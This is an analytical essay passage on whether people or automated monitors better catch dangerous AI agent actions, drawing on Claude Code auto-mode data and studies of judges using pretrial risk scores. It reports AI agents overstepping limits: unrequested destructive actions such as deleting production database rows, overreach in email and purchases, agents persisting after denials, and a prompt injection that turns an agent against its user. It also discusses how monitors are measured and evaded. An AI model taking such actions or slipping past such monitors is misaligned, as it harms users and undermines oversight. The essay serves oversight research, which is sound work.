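The closest thing to a measurement of the overall effect comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm at the level of deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is encouraging, but users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. It also doesn't show whether agents in auto mode attempted less harm or the monitor stopped them more often, and the period was too short to show whether anyone was adapting.

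To measure feedback, an operator first needs to know what happens without the monitor. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework leaves out this case. The paper distinguishes the effect of deploying a model from the effect of replacing it with a retrained one. Running a monitor silently for a period, without blocking anything, would provide the baseline. The operator could then turn blocking on while keeping the same agent, and later change the agent while keeping the same monitor. If the monitor and the agent change in the same week, as can easily happen when a company releases a new model, the operator can't tell which one caused a change in the number of blocks.

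To interpret the number of blocks, the operator also needs the share of sessions that run without the monitor, a log of what the agent did after each block, and a random sample of allowed actions that people have checked for harm. A fixed set of planted actions that developers never use for training would show whether the monitor had changed. If it hadn't, the other records would help explain a trend in blocks.

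| Trend | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer blocks and less harm among allowed actions | Agents are attempting less harm |
| Fewer blocks but more harm among allowed actions | Agents or attackers have moved to actions the monitor misses |
| Fewer blocks and more sessions without the monitor | Users are turning it off |
| More blocks, mostly repeats within a session | Agents are persisting after a denial |

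Because harm is rare, the sample of allowed actions would have to be very large or cover many months. Reviewers will be tempted to look where they have found harm before, which would recreate the patrol problem. If database commands and emails are equally common and equally likely to be harmful, but reviewers check 90% of the commands and 10% of the emails, they will find nine times as many harmful commands as harmful emails. Dividing each count by the share of that kind of action checked removes the distortion, as long as reviewers check some actions of every kind.

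A staggered rollout would help separate the monitor's effect from other changes. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and Team subscribers from August 14, 2026, but left it optional for Enterprise customers for longer. If individual and Team users began to bypass permission checks less often while only they had the new default, and Enterprise users didn't, the default would be the most likely cause. The two groups do different work, so the comparison should use the change in each group's rate rather than the rate itself.

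## Do judges follow risk scores, and do their decisions improve?

Judges follow risk scores only part of the time, and seeing a score moves their decisions slightly toward its recommendation. In the final results of a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that shift had no measurable effect on crime, missed hearings or time in jail. The evidence is mixed on whether judges should follow the scores more closely. Some studies find that most overrides make decisions less accurate, while others find that the tool alone would do worse than the judge.

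### The Dane County trial

At a first hearing in Dane County, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can leave on a signature bond, a signed promise to return. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the clerk's office calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group because only the clerk knew which number came next.

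In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details of the arrest or criminal history. The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

The most detailed analysis, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2025. It uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the trial's cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the PSA (284 of 943) and 24% of cases with it (232 of 948). Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10.

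The judge hadn't seen the tool's recommendation in those cases, so the 30% disagreement is not an override rate. Both favoured signature bonds in most cases, so unrelated decisions made at the same rates would have matched 57% of the time. The 70% agreement therefore doesn't mean that the judge and the tool assessed people alike.

Showing the judge the PSA changed which defendants had to pay bail more than it changed how many did. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases without the PSA and 26% with it.

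Random assignment makes it possible to compare the judge's errors with and without the recommendations, despite the missing outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judge required bail unnecessarily or gave a signature bond to someone who was then arrested again, either overall or for men, women, white or non-white defendants. Seeing the recommendations also didn't make the judge clearly better at choosing which ones to reject.

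The PSA would have done worse than the judge on its own. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and for new crime, its recommendations would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in a 2024 preprint that the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's for missed hearings and for violence, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same inputs as the PSA.

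How much this matters depends on how bad each error is. For new crime, the judge was clearly preferable to the PSA alone if an unnecessary bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much as a missed offence. At lower ratios, the data were inconclusive. The PSA was not clearly preferable at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of people in the PSA group had a new offence, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Violent offences, missed hearings, days in jail and racial gaps did not change significantly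 either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, where the rate of missed hearings rose only modestly with the score. The other is that bail rarely changes what people do. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to pay bail.

If the second explanation is right, even a much better score could have changed few outcomes. Suppose that seeing a score changes the bail decision for 10% of people, and that the new decision changes the outcome for 5% of them. Outcomes would then differ for only 0.5% of people, probably too few for a trial of this size to detect. The null result may therefore be due as much to the limited effect of bail as to the risk scores.

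### The Utah trial

A second trial took place in four Utah counties, where judges were much harsher than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests. The trial randomly assigned whether judges saw the PSA for each defendant, and kept that assignment for any later arrest. Judges made their decisions without a hearing, using the charges, the officer's sworn account, any online search of criminal history and, for half the defendants, the PSA.

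| Share of cases | Dane County, PSA withheld | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA withheld | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge was harsher | 9% | 7% | 53% | 46% |
| Judge was more lenient | 21% | 17% | 5% | 6% |

Agreement rose by about six points in both places, but the practical effect differed. In Utah, the share of people judges released without bail rose from 18% to 24%, a statistically significant increase. Even so, judges who saw the PSA rejected most of its recommendations for release.

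The Utah data also suggest that the PSA contained information the judges had not used. Among people whom judges released without bail and without seeing the PSA, 9.8% of those the PSA would also have recommended releasing had a new arrest, compared with 17.4% of the others. Among people whom judges did not release without bail, the rates were 14.0% and 23.1%. The judges' decisions were informative too, because people they treated more harshly had higher rates of new arrest within each PSA category. These are raw comparisons, and bail itself may have affected the rates.

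Imai and colleagues argue that we can't say whether the PSA improved judges' decisions without deciding how much each outcome matters. They sort defendants into four types, according to whether they would be arrested again if released without bail and if given cash bail. The first type would be arrested in neither case and the second in both. Cash bail would prevent an arrest for the third type and cause one for the fourth. An ordinary risk score describes only what would happen without bail, so it can't show which defendants bail would keep from being arrested again and which it wouldn't affect.

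In the Utah analysis, decisions made with the PSA are better under a wider range of assumptions as the burden assigned to bail increases, which makes sense because the PSA led judges to require bail less often. At many other settings, the comparison is ambiguous. The approach also needs stronger assumptions than the Dane County analysis, including that the researchers could see everything that affected both the judge's decision and the outcome. This assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts because the judges decided from files that the researchers obtained.

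### When whole states adopt a score

Experiments show what happens when a judge sees risk scores for some defendants. Studies of Kentucky and Virginia found that the scores' influence on judges faded after each state adopted them.

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, two years before it began using the PSA. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) followed bail decisions before and after the change. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson also found that missed hearings and pretrial crime rose, while total pretrial release increased only slightly because many people had previously been able to pay bail. The law also encouraged release in other ways, so the study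 measures the effect of the reform rather than of the score alone.

Alex Albright's study of the same reform, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges overrode recommendations to release moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendants were Black than when they were white and otherwise similar. *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, in Criminal Legal News, describes judges as reading "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. Judges could therefore treat two people with the same label differently even if the label was equally accurate for both.

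Virginia began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. A low score on its tool for nonviolent offences produced a recommendation to divert the person from jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. These people should be nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges paid attention to the score, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

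Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Nonviolent offenders as a group were no less likely to be locked up. Judges had shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones, which should have reduced crime if the scores improved their predictions. They found no robust evidence that it did, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

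Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the relative increase would have been 15 points. By departing from the recommendations, judges gave up some of the crime reduction that the tool's designers expected.

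Stevenson and Doleac also used the same cutoffs to test whether prison made people more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled the benefit of holding riskier people. They found no sign of this, and incarceration reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing. Even their own prediction model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, so there was little that any score could contribute.

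Virginia's separate tool for sexual offences could only extend the range of recommended sentences upward, yet average sentences fell after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame if someone they treated leniently reoffended. This is speculative, but if it is right, a score can change decisions without improving anyone's estimate of the risk.

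*Judging Risk*, which combined Virginia sentencing data with a survey, found that behind the averages, judges varied greatly in their use of the scores and disagreed about whether they should use them at all. In Stevenson and Doleac's data, racial gaps in sentencing did not widen in the state as a whole but did widen in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

### Do overrides make predictions better or worse?

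An override helps prediction if the person making it knows something relevant that the score omits. In Paul Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. But people often think they have found such an exception when they haven't.

The further a risk score is from the court's threshold, the stronger the evidence a judge needs to override it. Suppose a court requires bail if the chance of a new offence is above 50%, and the score puts a defendant's chance at 20%. The odds are 1 to 4, so a fact justifies an override only if it is at least four times as common among people who reoffend as among similar people who don't. At a score of 45%, the fact needs to be only about 1.2 times as common.

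Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used the near-random assignment of bail cases to judges to test judges' overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, first released in 2023. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

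Probation and parole officers can also override scores, usually to place someone under closer supervision. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied overrides in Ontario of the LS/CMI (Level of Service/Case Management Inventory), a successor to the LSI-R. Officers tended to raise the risk level, especially for people convicted of sexual offences, and the adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the originals. "Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction" (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for the Post Conviction Risk Assessment in federal probation.

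Lower accuracy does not prove that these officers predicted badly. Some agencies require closer supervision for anyone convicted of a sexual offence, whatever the score. An officer may worry more about a small chance of a very serious crime than a large chance of shoplifting. If the study counts any new arrest as reoffending, both kinds of override will look like errors. Closer supervision may also prevent offences, which would make a justified override look unnecessary.

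### Why the studies disagree

In Dane County, the PSA alone did worse than the judge. That finding is compatible with the evidence against overrides because the studies addressed different questions.

The largest difference between the New York and Dane County studies is probably the threshold. In the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could match the judges' jailing rate, so the comparison tested which ranked defendants better. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge required it in 25%. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its recommendations are harsher. In an invented example, 25 of 100 defendants would reoffend.

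| Who decides | Bail required | Would have reoffended | Unnecessary bail | Missed reoffenders | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 8 | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Tool, harsher threshold | 36 | 13 | 23 | 12 | 35 |
| Tool, judge's bail rate | 25 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The same tool does worse than the judge at one threshold and better at the other. Dane County chose its threshold when it decided how scores should translate into recommendations, so the trial's result for the PSA alone partly reflects that policy and doesn't show that the judge ranked people better than the PSA did.

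How good the tool's recommendations look also depends on the outcome used to judge them. New violence followed in only about 5% of the Dane County cases. If violence were the only outcome that counted, and 5% of people would commit it if released on a signature bond, at least 31 of every 36 recommendations for bail would be unnecessary, however well the tool ranked people. The recommendations also account for missed hearings and nonviolent crime, so judging them on violence alone makes them look worse than they are.

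Jurisdictions differ in how well a tool works and in what judges know. The PSA was poor at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk people in Dane County, which left more room for a judge to improve on it. Lawyers there could also tell the judge about a steady job or a relative nearby, while judges in Utah had only a file. A live hearing gives a judge more chances to learn a fact that justifies overriding the score, but also more chances to be swayed by something irrelevant. No study has compared the same judges and tool with and without a hearing, so how much hearings contribute to the differences between jurisdictions is unknown.

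Finally, an average for a court can hide differences between judges. If nine judges in ten make poor overrides and one makes good ones, a trial involving only the tenth would reach the opposite conclusion from a study of all ten. The studies therefore don't establish that judges should always follow the score or that their discretion will correct its errors. A court would have to test its own recommendations, at the threshold it uses, against its judges' decisions.

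### Can a judge serve as a safeguard?

Many governments permit algorithms on the condition that a person makes the final decision. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues against relying on human oversight. It argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they fail to identify which recommendations are wrong and may override the right ones. It also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable and shifts blame from the agency that adopted the tool to the person who uses it.

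Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and, if they rely on human oversight, to show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt the tool. This would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the judge or the defendant. He doesn't conclude that the algorithm should decide alone.

Much of the evidence above supports the first objection. Most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues made poor overrides, and judges in Kentucky and Virginia applied the scores differently by race. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which members of the public were more likely to raise their risk estimates in response to a score when the defendant was Black.

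Yacoby and colleagues found that one popular way of explaining a risk tool's recommendations made no difference to judges. They asked eight judges who already used the PSA to think aloud while deciding invented cases. After each decision, the judges saw how the recommendation would have changed if one fact about the defendant had been different, such as having one fewer conviction. This was meant to show how sensitive the tool was to small changes. At first, the judges thought the changes were real. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to judge the defendant in front of them. Coaching didn't help. The study was small and artificial, but the judges' reactions were very consistent.

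Dane County is partial evidence on the other side. Seeing the PSA did not make the judge more accurate, but the judge's discretion prevented some of the tool's errors, because binding recommendations would have made more people pay bail unnecessarily. In Utah, discretion blocked some of the tool's benefits instead, as judges demanded bail from many people whom the PSA would have released. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that judges ignore recommendations often enough to limit any effect on money bail and detention.

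Defenders of judicial discretion can also reply that accuracy is the wrong standard. A sentencing judge also has to consider blame, mercy and proportion, which a risk score leaves out. A Virginia judge who gives a lenient sentence to a 19-year-old with a high score may accept the score as accurate and still think that a teenager deserves another chance. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' prediction errors by counting such choices among them.

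This is a good reason not to force judges to follow the scores, but a weaker reason to count on judges as a safeguard, because a judge who is lenient toward young people isn't checking whether their scores are correct. Other aims can't justify treating Black and white defendants differently when they have the same score and similar cases. These aims also apply less at a bail hearing, where the defendant is legally innocent and the main questions are whether the person will return to court and stay out of trouble.

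Courts could learn more about overrides by having judges record a reason for each one. A judge who overrides a score because the defendant seems more dangerous than it suggests is making a prediction. Researchers can compare a group of such predictions with later outcomes, adjusting for the outcomes that detention hides. If the reason is the defendant's youth, outcomes can't show whether the judge was right, because that depends on what punishment is for. Legislators or appeal courts are better placed to answer that question than researchers validating the score.

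## Do people catch dangerous agent actions when asked to approve them?

People mostly don't catch them. In the largest test so far, people who approved an agent's commands one at a time stopped about one in seven clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked nearly nine in ten of the same commands. People did better in smaller studies where harmful requests were common, but still approved between a quarter and just over half of them.

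### What approval rates can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. We can't tell from these rates how many dangerous commands users approved. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only that one approves 99.9%. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 prompts in every 1,000, at least 29 of which are not dangerous, and they could still approve the one that is. The rate may have risen from 93% to 97% because users became less careful, or because agents asked for fewer things that anyone would refuse.

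In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people can also keep approving out of fatigue.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they look harder at plans than at commands. That may be true, but a plan also gives them more to object to. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) revised plans with their agents to avoid pitfalls, so rejecting a plan can be an ordinary way to improve it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. Among their reasons, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and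 only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

To find out whether people notice danger, a researcher has to plant a dangerous request and count how many people approve it.

### The test with planted commands

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic published how many of these commands the testers blocked, how many auto mode blocked, and how many only one of the two blocked. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these by subtraction.

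| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. People blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, where their help would have been most useful. Perhaps the commands that auto mode missed looked more routine to people too.

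People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who click through prompts without reading may reach the fiftieth sooner, which could account for part of the drop. Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six people approved a dangerous command near the start.

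The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer protecting real work might read prompts more carefully. The company that makes the monitor commissioned the study and published it in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The post omits the commands and the rate at which testers refused harmless prompts. Without that rate, we can't tell whether people failed to recognise danger or hardly refused anything. If testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, which is the share of all prompts that ordinary users refuse, a refusal would multiply the odds that an action was dangerous by about 4.5. A flag from auto mode multiplies those odds by about 208, based on its published error rates.

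These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate of how well a careful engineer would do on a production system, but their effect would have to be very large to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points.

### The flagged sessions

The comparison of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged showed a difference in the same direction. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

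However, these are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions its systems flagged. Auto mode could therefore have the higher rate of serious unrequested harm across all sessions. For example, if the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, such harm would occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions.

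Users also chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was. Randomly assigning users to a mode would solve this, but Anthropic reports no such trial. The grading could also favour auto mode, because a model rated how explicitly the user had asked for each action. If that model classifies a vague request as permission, as auto mode's monitor often does, it will miss some of the monitor's mistakes.

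### Studies by outsiders

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

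People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. In a second group, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, and chance could easily produce the difference. Some approvals are easy to defend, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as going too far but which 88% of the first group allowed. Excluding that action, the first group blocked 68% and the second blocked 60%.

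Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people decide better when a prompt includes more information. Each of the 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user says that an outside auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

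With only a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 32.5% when the prompt included the exact command, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps, and to 24.2% when the display also connected those steps to their consequence, although the second drop could be due to chance. Between the short description and the fullest display, the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds and approval of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%.

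| Who reviewed what | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, every prompt | One per session | 13.6% |
| Simulated day, every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Simulated day, only actions a model referred | 70% | 53.9% |
| Volunteers, short description | 50% | 45.0% |
| Volunteers, consequence shown | 50% | 75.8% |

The share of harmful requests that people stopped was three to six times as high in the outside studies as in Anthropic's. The tasks and participants differed in many ways, so the rarity of harmful requests may not be the only reason. But few workplaces resemble a test in which half the requests are harmful, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

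Developers' own accounts suggest that many don't look closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, which included running destructive commands and reading files that hold secrets. The figure was 61% among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance can explain. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

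Some prompts also give people little to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

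### Why people miss what is rare

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search airport baggage, medical scans and letters on a screen. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

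*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they would report one. Rarity had no reliable effect on their ability to distinguish targets from other items.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve for each type of command, with an average of 0 for harmless commands, 2 for dangerous ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both.

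| Suspicion needed to refuse | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones in all three rows. Someone who refused 16% of harmless commands would make an agent nearly unusable, so it is natural for reviewers to drift toward the bottom row, where they approve most of the dangerous commands.

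In the meta-analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Developers get similar feedback when the commands they approve keep turning out fine, although none of these studies tested approvals. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices, so experience may offer little protection. Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts in smaller studies, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be weaker than their average. But most of the experiments had targets in 2 to 5% of searches, and dangerous commands are probably much rarer than that.

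Inattention could explain many of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If developers' minds wander similarly, sending them fewer approval prompts should help more than telling them to be stricter.

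Checking email for malicious messages is closer to reading a command than a letter-search task is. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 20%, 5% or 1% of messages were malicious, and concludes that attackers have the advantage when attacks are infrequent.

Dangerous actions are hard to catch for reasons besides their rarity. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but often missed faults that caused no visible failure, while feeling confident. A dangerous command also causes no visible failure until it runs. In *Are You Sure?*, a study of 303 people by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), fewer than one in ten noticed that an attacker had turned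 their agent against them.

One remedy is to make targets less rare by planting some. Airports in many countries use Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to an X-ray image and tells screeners when they have found it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed fewer real targets when 50 planted ones were scattered among 250 ordinary searches. However, the benefit depended on how closely the real targets matched the planted ones. In breast screening, planting cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

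A company could plant fake dangerous commands among its permission prompts, much as Anthropic's study did, both to give its reviewers practice and to measure how many they catch. If Becker's results carry over, reviewers who practised on file deletions might still miss an attempt to upload a password.

### Judges and developers

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation departed from it in about a quarter of cases in Dane County and half in Utah, while developers refuse 3% of approval prompts. These rates measure different things, because judges are responding to a recommendation about a person and developers to an agent's request. No study compares the two groups, but several differences in their work could explain why judges depart from recommendations more often than developers refuse requests.

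Judges deal with common harms. More than a quarter of the people in the Dane County trial had a new offence, so a judge who expects trouble will often be right. Judges also have more time, since lawyers can argue over a defendant at a hearing, whereas the first group in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each action. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Developers also usually click "approve" alone and may never have to explain why, while a judge makes a formal decision and may be blamed if someone they release commits a crime.

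The judge also has a police account of the arrest and often a criminal history, while the developer may have one line of code. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about agent security, gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests. The program that fetches the files is malicious. A reviewer who saw only the command would have no reason to refuse it, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

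Departing from a recommendation more often doesn't make judges better reviewers, since many of their overrides make predictions worse.

### Asking people only about flagged actions

In most of these tests, people reviewed every action without a score or a monitor's flag, as users do in Claude Code's manual mode. A person who reviews only flagged actions sees harmful ones more often. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, about 17% of auto mode's flags are correct. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a similar system that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack.

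The only direct test here comes from the second group in Yan's study. In that group, 70% of the actions referred to people went too far, and people approved nearly half of those. The prompts described each action neutrally, so people might have caught more with an explicit warning.

Asking a person can also let through commands that the monitor would have blocked. In Anthropic's test, the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. If auto mode had asked the testers about those commands instead, and its flag hadn't changed their decisions, only 137 of the 1,053 commands would have been stopped. In the earlier comparison of allowing, asking and blocking, asking a reviewer who stops 13.6% of harmful actions has the lowest expected loss only when the probability of harm is between 1.5% and 6.3%. If the reviewer stops 5%, the range shrinks to between 4% and 5.7%. Above those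 ranges, blocking has the lowest expected loss.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate and finds that more oversight helps only up to a point. The paper calls for a study with real reviewers to measure how quickly they tire.

After a single block in auto mode, the agent usually tries another approach, but it may ask the user for approval. Ordinary prompts return only after repeated blocks, when the user can review several attempts instead of a single command. In both cases, the user has seen few other prompts, which should help them pay attention, but a user who has waited an hour for a result may be in a hurry to approve. Neither Anthropic's tests nor the outside studies measured how well people decide in these situations.

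### Routine commands and high-stakes ones

For routine commands, the evidence favours a monitor over human approval. People miss most of the dangerous ones, and some find the prompts so tiresome that they loosen or switch off the checks. Trębacz and colleagues note that users may approve a command because they lack the expertise to understand it, a problem that reducing fatigue would not solve. Monitors also save a lot of time. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

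The best argument for keeping people involved is that they know what they meant. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were misjudgements about what the user had agreed to, which the user can settle immediately. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

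Anthropic has published stories about customers who review some agent actions themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks each tool call by hand when an agent is working on production systems. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These examples show where experienced users want control, but not how many mistakes their reviews catch.

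High stakes don't guarantee careful review. In Anthropic's test, 86% of people approved the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. For six of the seven types of action in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did.

A person reviewing a production change therefore needs more than a routine prompt. The prompt should show what the command will do as well as its text. Developers in the same survey who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without checking, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check. Timing matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that 48 people supervising agents on long tasks finished 13.5% faster when they could confirm the work at intermediate points,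 and 81% preferred this.

If an action should never happen, a fixed rule that blocks it is safer than asking a person to approve it. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach without stopping anything the task required, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

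A user who leaves auto mode to check commands by hand loses its monitor, which blocked 89% of the planted commands. On production systems, it would be safer to keep the monitor and have a person review the commands it allows. This review would have caught only six more commands in Anthropic's test, but the testers had no project of their own to protect. An engineer who knows which database is live and what the team agreed to delete could notice problems that neither the testers nor the monitor could.
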